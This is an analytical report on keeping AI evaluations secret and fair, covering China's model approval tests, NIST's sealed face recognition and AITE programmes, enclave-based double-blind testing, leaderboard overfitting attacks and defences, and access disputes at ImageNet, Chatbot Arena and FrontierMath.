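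That account comes from one anonymous employee at one company, and no similar first-hand account from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The Guangzhou guide states that companies will get feedback after failing the provincial test, but not how detailed it will be. Indirect evidence suggests that the test remained hard to understand. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by 9to5Mac, described a "cottage industry" of agencies that help companies pass. Companies may hire these agencies simply because there is a lot of paperwork, but the agencies' advice is more useful if officials don't explain their decisions.

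A company that doesn't know which answer caused a failure has good reason to block more than it needs to. Missing one forbidden answer may set it back months, while refusing a few harmless questions does it little harm if it stays under the 5% limit on such refusals. The Financial Times reported that some companies had their models reject every question about President Xi Jinping.

Other signs of over-blocking are harder to interpret. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) found that an updated DeepSeek model said less about territorial disputes in the South China Sea than the version from four months earlier, and defended China's position more firmly. The company may have been reacting to a test, to new instructions or to its own judgment of the risk. Woo's *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) reported that much of the censorship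 disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. This suggests companies do much of the blocking with separate filters, which they can tighten quickly after a failed test without retraining the model.

Vague feedback also encourages leakage. A company that has passed can tell another what officials asked, and an agency with many clients can collect questions from all of them. Neither the Hangzhou employee nor the reports about agencies mention anyone passing on actual test questions. But a company with friends in the industry, or enough money for a good agency, can learn more from a failure than one with neither.

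Officials could give companies more useful feedback without revealing the test questions. The 31 risks are already public, so the CAC could report how many answers failed under each one, then use new questions for the next attempt. A company that failed on separatism would know it didn't need to tighten its answers about medicine. The CAC may prefer vague feedback because companies that are unsure of the limits will censor themselves more. But vague feedback also makes it hard to tell whether a model passed because its safeguards are accurate or because it avoids whole subjects.

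### Whether established companies have an advantage

Some companies helped write the rules that they and their rivals have to follow. Both documents list Baidu, Huawei's and Alibaba's cloud businesses, and MiniMax among their drafters. DeepSeek and 01.AI joined the list for the 2025 standard. Moonshot, which the Financial Times named among the companies that officials tested, is on neither list. NetEase's business services company helped draft the 2025 standard, and NetEase sells advice on how to comply.

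Companies that help draft the rules can learn early what they will require and try to change them. A Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba said in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. The drafters of both documents also included government bodies, such as a police ministry research institute, and company staff who worked with officials may know whom to ask when a rejection is unclear. This does not show that the companies saw the officials' questions or passed more quickly.

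It is hard to check how applicants fare, because the CAC publishes only successful registrations. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said a company can't really fail, since it can always change its model and try again. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of China's 305 models had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had registered, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Many companies evidently pass, but the total does not show how long they waited or how many attempts they needed.

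A developer whose model is approved earlier can gain rival start-ups as customers, because they can avoid the full test by using its model. A company that builds an app on another developer's registered model needs only a lighter registration with a local office, and the Guangzhou guide exempts it from submitting a safety report. By the end of October, 955 apps and features had registered this way. 9to5Mac reported that foreign companies had to use approved Chinese-owned models, and Apple made a deal with Alibaba for its Chinese service.

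Established companies may also face less scrutiny when they improve a model. The standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update, but doesn't define "important". The CAC's notice recorded only one change to an existing registration in September and October 2026. Developers update their models often, so most updates probably don't lead to a new public entry, although officials may check some privately. If officials don't check an update, an established company can release a better model after doing just its own tests, while a newcomer has to pass an official test with its first model.

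The CAC could make these advantages visible without revealing any test questions by publishing, for each successful application, the waiting time, the number of attempts and the province that handled it.

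## Sealed test data at the US standards institute

NIST was testing competing products on secret data long before it set up CAISI. Companies send their face recognition software to the institute, which runs it on NIST computers against photos the companies never see and names each company when it publishes the results. In July 2026 NIST began a similar programme for AI models, separate from CAISI's national-security testing.

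### How the face recognition tests work

Facial recognition software either checks whether two photos show the same person or searches for one face in a large collection. NIST used to test it every two to four years. In 2017, when companies wanted more frequent evaluations, NIST began accepting software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). For a December 2019 report, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photos.

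Entry is free and open to developers worldwide. In the usual process, described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a vendor makes its software work with a published programming interface, runs it on a set of validation images, encrypts the package and sends NIST a link. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the validation images only show whether the software gives the same output at NIST as at the vendor. They don't necessarily resemble the test photos, so the vendor can find an installation error without learning much about the test. The UK institute could use a similar check to catch problems such as the faulty configuration of GPT-5.5 early enough to fix them.

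NIST gives vendors no training photos, and their software must not adapt to the photos it processes during the test. The software also must not contact a server, because it could then send the photos back to the vendor. If NIST detects an attempt to contact one, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete all its reports, and it may make the violation public. The FAQ doesn't mention any vendor that has received this penalty.

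### Limits on entries

A vendor can submit software to each main type of test once every four months. Grother and colleagues say this limit is meant to slow developers' tuning of their software to the test data and to save computing power. The limit was still in force when NIST last updated *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), in April 2025. Three scores a year give a vendor little information to guide adaptive overfitting, and because the test uses so many photos, luck affects each score much less than it would on a test of a few hundred items.

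A vendor could get round the limit by entering under several names. The January 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* therefore bans anonymous entries and requires signed paper forms with business cards. NIST also refuses generic email addresses and expects each organisation to have a real web presence. These checks make fake entrants harder to create, but they might not stop two related companies both entering.

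A vendor can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results it obtains, so the vendor can't try several versions and reveal only the best. NIST makes a small exception for software that crashes or runs too slowly, which it sends back for repair without posting a score.

NIST's main results page lists each vendor's two most recent algorithms, even if an older one was more accurate. When the institute gets new photos, it normally tests only those two algorithms on them. New photos help expose overfitting, because software tuned to the old photos would probably perform worse relative to its rivals.

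### What vendors learn and may claim

NIST reports error rates for whole datasets, groups of people and types of image, along with speed and memory use. A vendor that does badly on police mugshots can train on more mugshots, which should make its software better at recognising people in any mugshot. Government evaluators could give AI developers the same kind of feedback on capability tests, if each category has enough items that its score doesn't reveal individual ones.

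When a vendor asks a question, NIST can also add its answer to the public test plan, which gives competitors the same information. But the agreement leaves this to NIST's discretion, so a vendor could still learn something useful in a private exchange.

Vendors may advertise their results if they include a link to the test website and a statement that NIST does not endorse any product. Good results are valuable because buyers often expect or require NIST testing, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*. Vendors choose the most flattering comparison. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* reports that ROC claimed first place among American developers, and Biometric Update also reported that NEC claimed the highest score in four of eight categories. Such claims can be accurate but misleading, though customers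 can check them against the full results.

Customers have a harder time checking whether they are buying the software that NIST tested. The agreement doesn't require a submission to be commercially available, so a vendor could enter a special version and sell a different one. AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer changes its model between testing and release.

### The new programme for AI models

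NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE, on 27 July. It has two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an original dataset that others can't access and a task for models to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data. Anyone can apply, but participants must accept a participation agreement and follow the evaluation rules.

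In each of the first three tasks, a model receives an image and some text and must produce a written answer. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their sizes and measures.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control: interpreting images used to tune tiny electronic devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation: checking images of possible genetic differences | 10,000 | Average error rate |
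| Public safety: recognising events such as emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

The smaller tests give less precise results. If items vary equally in difficulty, a score from 641 trials has about four times as much random error as one from 10,000. NIST plans to publish each score on a public leaderboard with the model, dataset, task and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty measure should discourage readers from ranking models by small differences in score.

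In the programme's road map, published on 24 July, NIST (2026) promises to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. This prevents officials from testing a favoured company's model early, but doesn't guarantee any company a test date. NIST instead chooses the first data providers by how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact those tests would have. It expects to accept very few tests and models in the first of four phases, but eventually wants to run hundreds of tests.

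The road map sets no minimum time between submissions, although there is one for face recognition. NIST will need some limit once it has a public leaderboard, especially for the quantum test, where luck has more effect.

The data providers are another possible source of leakage. A company that supplied both a dataset and a model would know the test items, and "inaccessible to others" doesn't rule this out. NIST could leave a company's models off the leaderboard for its own dataset, or at least mark those scores. It would also need to consider the provider's close partners, who might have seen the data before NIST did.

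### Whether an API would break the seal

The FAQ in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* invites any model that can "adhere to the API", but NIST may still run the models on its own machines rather than test them on developers' servers. In the face recognition tests, an API is the programming interface that a vendor's software must use when it runs on NIST's machines. NIST's references to submitting models to a "sequestered" environment suggest a similar arrangement for AITE. The one example model at launch was open source, so NIST could run it without its developer's help.

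Closed models are harder to test fairly. If NIST tested one through an API on its developer's servers, the developer could keep the test images. That could give it an unfair advantage in the next round over competitors that had submitted their weights and never seen the images.

NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. That may satisfy a university or a small company, but a developer whose model cost billions of dollars may not want to hand over its weights on those terms. The largest models also need more computing power than a small testing programme is likely to have.

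### Keeping both secrets

CAISI is studying ways to test a model without the developer seeing the test items or the evaluator seeing the weights. On 27 March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes PySyft, software for working with data that its owner doesn't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) doesn't name a model, test or deadline. The results are supposed to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effect on workers' productivity.

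OpenMined has already tried the idea with other evaluators, using a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
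2. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. Both sides compare the hash with the one they expect.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its test items and scoring code. Everything travels encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
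5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them, and shuts down.

The code review is awkward because the code may also contain trade secrets. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't copy the test items, without learning how the model works. The evaluator can write its own code using a mock version of the model, which accepts the same kinds of input but reveals nothing valuable.

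### What the pilots achieved

The first pilot, in 2024, was a rehearsal with no secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

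The second pilot, whose results were published in August 2026, used real secrets. Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud service. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, used AILuminate safety benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

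Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle, but did not report how many hours these took. If every test needs new negotiations, they could easily use up the few days a state evaluator has before a release. A standard contract and code that both sides have already reviewed would help.

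Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. AVERI could not inspect all of the software that ran the model, or check it all against the approved list, because removing all of Google's private code from it would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm that it matches the published code. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

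An enclave is meant to protect its users from a dishonest cloud company, assuming that company doesn't collude with the chip maker. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the developer under test. The pilot still made an accidental leak much less likely than ordinary API access would have. To guard against a deliberate leak, an evaluator would do better to use a cloud company that doesn't develop AI models. This rules out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so it could be hard to find one with enough suitable chips.

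The model was also small enough to run on one chip. The most capable models need many chips, and the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model. Until someone shows that large enclaves work, evaluators can't rely on them for the models that worry governments most.

Enclaves also can't stop leakage through detailed feedback. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some figures, but nobody published a safety score.

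### Proving that rivals took the same test

Enclaves can also help with fairness. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that publishes a signed record of each test, containing the result and hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. Matching dataset hashes would let an evaluator show two competitors that they had faced the same items. To prove that the conditions were equal, the records would also have to include the number of attempts and other settings.

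The system also lets a user check that a model in service is the one that passed the test. Users could then detect when a face recognition vendor submits one version and sells another, but only if the vendor agreed to run its product in an enclave.

Processing 100,000 tokens in the prototype's enclave cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. Most of the gap arose because the enclave had to run on an ordinary processor. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expected these to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price, a much more cautious estimate than NVIDIA's 5%.

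The model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, also scored lower in the enclave, partly because it had to be compressed to fit. It answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly there and 58.9% on the graphics chip. An evaluator that tested one company's model in an enclave and another's outside it could mistake the enclave's effect for a difference in ability.

Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result easier to spot but increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights or the test items.

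### Auditing a test that nobody may see

Sealing a test protects it from developers but also prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes. A developer with a poor score might reasonably suspect that the answer key contained errors, or that the evaluator had replaced test items after seeing a competitor's results.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution to this problem. The benchmark tests whether AI agents discriminate by race or gender when making decisions about hiring, lending and medical care. The researchers keep some items private but publish a description of them, a hash of every item and a hash of the whole description. If they later changed an item, its hash would no longer match the published one.

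The hashes don't show what the items contain, so outsiders can't use them to confirm the description or judge the quality of the questions. Morla and colleagues therefore asked one expert in each of the three fields to rate the items, and the experts agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. NIST could likewise publish hashes of its datasets and let a few independent experts inspect the contents under a confidentiality agreement. If items are short or predictable, a developer could guess one, calculate its hash and look for a match. Adding a secret random string to each item before hashing it would prevent this.

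Morla and colleagues also put an unusual string of characters, called a canary, on every private item. If a model can reproduce the string, its developer may have trained it on the private items. But the string also appears in the benchmark's public files, so the model could have learned it there. A developer could delete the string before deliberately training on the items, so a canary is better at detecting accidental training than cheating.

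An auditor might not need to read the test items. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can run their own evaluations on private material without its owner revealing it. An auditor could use the same approach to count duplicates in a sealed test or search public online datasets for copies of its items. The evaluator would have to limit the number and detail of the auditor's queries, since enough precise queries could reveal the items.

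## What machine-learning leaderboards reveal through scores and unequal access

Sealing a test stops developers from reading the items, but they still learn their scores, which reveal information about the answers. Machine-learning researchers have studied this leak closely because their field relies on leaderboards, public rankings of competing systems on a shared test. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, usually gives competitors the test questions and withholds the answers. It scores each submission on one part of the test for a public leaderboard and uses the other part to choose the winner.

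### How scores give away hidden answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a competitor can climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a test has *n* yes-or-no items, and the organiser returns the percentage of correct answers for every answer sheet. In a slightly stronger version of their attack, the competitor takes four steps:

1. Fill in *k* answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item.
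2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scored below 50%.
4. Answer each item the way the majority of the sheets now do, and submit the result.

A random sheet gets about half of the *n* items right, but rarely exactly half. Its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), and its average distance from 50% is 1/√(2π*n*). After Step 3, every sheet scores at least 50%, so the chance that a sheet is right on any given item is 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*). With 1,000 items, that is 51.3%.

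One such sheet is almost useless, but the majority vote combines many small advantages. Across *k* sheets, the number of correct votes on an item averages *k*/2 + *k*/√(2π*n*), with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2. The majority is right if the number of correct votes is above *k*/2. Dividing the average surplus by the standard deviation gives √(2*k*/π*n*), so the final sheet's expected accuracy is about

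Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. For 100 submissions on 1,000 items, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half, so it uses only about half the submissions and would reach about 57% here. They proved that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). In their simulation, only 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted towards the leaderboard. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, but on the other 8,000 the final sheet did no better than random guessing.

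The accuracy depends only on the ratio of submissions to items:

| Submissions per 100 items | Accuracy with no skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 79% |

More detailed feedback makes this attack more effective. Suppose an evaluator splits a 1,000-item test into ten categories of 100 and reports a score for each. An attacker can then treat each category as a separate small test and score 79% instead of 60% with the same 100 submissions. Category scores are still safe if each developer gets only a few of them, but an evaluator that reports more detail should allow fewer attempts.

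A developer can carry out this attack without seeing the questions. A program that picks yes or no by scrambling the text of each question in a fixed way works like a random answer sheet, and the developer can later combine many such programs. An evaluator that inspected such a program would notice the trick immediately, but it would have more trouble noticing a developer that made ordinary changes to a real model and kept those that happened to raise the score.

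Rounding scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, and they calculated that this rounding would not stop the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion items. On a 1,000-item test, the organiser would have to round to increments of more than about three percentage points. If it reported only ten-point bands, such as 45–55%, nearly all the random answer sheets would get the same result. But an attacker could start from a sheet that scored at the edge of a band and see which changes moved it into the next one.

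### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of two points, a competitor that starts at 50% can see at most 25 new scores, no matter how many sheets it submits. With a margin of five points, almost every sheet after the first in the coin-toss attack would get the same reply, so the attacker wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

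The largest error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than the cube root of the logarithm of that number. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can rise tenfold, while the bound on the Ladder's error rises by about a quarter.

The margin is hard to choose, so they also designed a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the old one item by item and reports the new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's, with a few changes of place in the top ten, so honest competitors would have lost little.

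The Ladder is weaker when tests are small or a company has several identities. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a vulnerability that allows severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An organiser needs roughly eight times as many items to halve the Ladder's worst error. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) cut this to about six times by adding randomness.

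A state evaluator could keep every score for its own use and give developers only what the Ladder would report. But a developer whose new version got worse would then see its old score again and might not realise that it had damaged the model. This would work poorly for safeguard tests, because the developer needs to know about every new weakness.

### The reusable holdout

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) takes a different approach, adding random noise to some of the answers a researcher gets about a model's performance. The researcher works freely with one set of data, while an algorithm controls access to a second, held-out set. When the researcher asks how well a model does, the algorithm compares the model's scores on the two sets.

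- If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the algorithm returns the score on the open set, which the researcher already knew.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with a small random error added.

The algorithm also varies the threshold at random, so the researcher can't find its exact position. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that changing any one record hardly affects them. Replies that barely depend on any single test item can't reveal much about that item.

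Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with 20,000 examples whose labels were random, so no model could predict them correctly more than half the time. They split the examples equally into an open set and a held-out set, then chose the 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels best, checking each against the held-out set in the ordinary way. The resulting model appeared to be more than 63% accurate, even on the held-out set. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

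The protection eventually runs out. Hardt (2015), in a blog post also called *The reusable holdout*, explained that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples. Cases where the researcher has overfitted use up most of this allowance, while replies that only confirm the open score use very little.

A government could adapt the method by publishing a practice set and drawing a secret set from the same pool. A developer whose practice score was accurate would learn only that the two scores matched, while one that had trained too closely on the practice items would get a warning. But many government tests are too small for this. On a set of 95 tasks like the UK institute's, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points, so a one-point threshold for the gap between the two scores would be meaningless.

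### Less overfitting than feared

Adaptive overfitting was rarer in practice than this theory might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared each submission's score on the public part of the test with its score on the part that competitors could not use for feedback. If competitors had adapted to the public part, their scores on the other part should have been lower.

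Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that reusing a test inflates scores. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious fault. One contest had only 400 public items and 100 private ones. Another, about decoding brain activity, split its test by person, so the two parts weren't really comparable. They even questioned whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable.

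In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the same worry using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photos that researchers had used to compare image-recognition systems for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

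The pattern of drops across models suggests a cause other than overfitting. Later models had more chance to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made their scores fall furthest, but they fell slightly less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could almost recover the old scores by choosing only the easiest new images.

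The damage may have been so small for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their old one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Mania and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that ImageNet models tend to agree in their predictions, and proved that this similarity reduces overfitting, since a hundred similar models reveal much less about a test than a hundred random answer sheets would.

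Kaggle's rules probably helped too. The public leaderboard doesn't decide the winner, so competitors who overfit to it mostly hurt themselves. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one such team in a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically, and it came first there but eighth in the final ranking.

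*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, describing public leaderboards as easy to overfit. Its clearest examples are the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. These show that serious overfitting can happen, but the 2019 study is better evidence of how often it does.

### What has changed since 2019

The 2019 results come from competitors who mostly trained on data supplied for the task. Contamination is a much bigger problem for large language models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering tests. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time. Checking only for adaptive overfitting would miss this kind of leak.

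Some tests also now receive far more submissions relative to their size. By 2024, ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). A single attacker who received that many scores on 100 yes-or-no items could work out practically every answer. The real leak must be much smaller, because the scores went to many competitors and the puzzles have far more than two possible answers. Even so, the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

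AI developers also have different incentives from Kaggle competitors. A Kaggle competitor faces a final test on unused data, but an AI developer can advertise its score on the repeated test and may never face another. The reassuring results therefore apply best to a state evaluator that uses a large test for feedback and keeps fresh items for the final measurement. They are weaker evidence for a small test that the same few companies take repeatedly.

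### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet's organisers ran a server that scored systems on 100,000 images with secret labels, and limited each team to two submissions a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months, roughly four times its allowance.

The large test set limited how much Baidu could gain from luck. If 200 equally good systems each have a true error rate of 5%, and luck affects each one independently, the luckiest will appear to have an error rate of about 4.8%. Variants of one system make many of the same mistakes, so Baidu's gain would have been smaller. But the leading systems were then only a few tenths of a percentage point apart, so even a small gain could affect who came first. The extra scores could also have helped Baidu decide which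 changes to keep.

The organisers found the excess submissions in the server's records. Baidu apologised, and the organisers asked it not to submit for 12 months. The limit was reasonable, but the server enforced it per account instead of per company. NIST's identity checks for face recognition vendors address the same weakness.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Baidu broke a rule that applied to everyone, but on Chatbot Arena some companies gained an advantage with the organisers' permission. The site, which opened in 2023 as an academic project, lets anyone ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and puts its chance of beating model *j* at π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

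Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate image leaderboard. They found no private versions from academic laboratories, which suggested to them that only certain developers knew about the option.

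Many of the researchers who exposed private testing on the site worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there, and they disclosed this. They began to investigate because one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting few votes, and the site's public rules didn't explain why. When they asked the organisers in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several versions privately. They then collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons to see which developers were doing so.

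#### How much choosing the best version helps

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margins of error of about 20 points, but a developer allowed to hide the lower score would have gained those places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

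They also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. The rebuttal's own simulation of 50 identical entries found a gain of about a tenth of the 100 points it attributed to the paper.

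Both sides could be right about different situations. If all the versions are equally good, the best score comes only from luck. With margins of error like those in Cohere's experiment, the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above average. Collecting four times as many votes would halve that lead. If the versions really differ, the gain can be much larger, but part of it is real, since the developer has found the version that the site's users like best. That gain isn't evidence that the chosen version is better at anything else.

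#### What developers learn from users' questions

Developers also collect data through private versions of their models. Developers that provide their models through an API can see every question the site sends them, while those whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from their models' comparisons. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

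Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

Old questions are useful because users repeat them, and about 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU.

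| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the training didn't make the model better at everything. The gain could still be worthwhile, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without improving on MMLU. The experiment can't show that OpenAI, Google or any other company trained on its Arena data, although Singh and colleagues thought it likely.

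Unequal access matters when comparing developers, even if the improvement is real. A company with a fifth of the data can prepare for next month's questions much better than one with almost none. API access can create the same imbalance in a government test.

#### The operator's reply

According to The Decoder, the Arena's operators replied that they published a score only for the model a company released and tried to meet every company's request for testing. They disputed that submitting more versions automatically gives a company an advantage. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the reply didn't address the problem of companies choosing their best score and hiding the others.

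In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. If a company has tested more than 10 versions at once, the site will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

New votes correct well for luck because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. But a company that tests exactly 10 identical versions can still expect to gain about 15 points by luck, compared with 20 for 27 versions, and its score gets no label. The company also keeps the questions it collected during testing, even when new votes are used.

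Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules that would require publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would end selective reporting, as NIST's similar rule does for face recognition. But it might also discourage developers from testing early models they expect to do badly, and a government looking for dangers would want those models tested.

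They also called for equal rules on showing and retiring models. Of 243 public models, the site had almost stopped showing 205, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. Retiring models can distort the ranking when users' questions change. In one simulation, four models were compared mainly on one kind of task and then mainly on another. Retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order of all four, because it was never compared on the newer tasks. A government that compares a new model with a rival's score from last year has a similar problem if its test has changed since.

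### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test may also have an advantage. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept largely secret. OpenAI announced a high score on it in December 2024. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only after that announcement.

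Epoch AI said in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a separate set that Epoch was withholding. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the material for training, and there is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But it could still have benefited by, for example, using the problems to decide which version of a model to release, which its competitors could not do.

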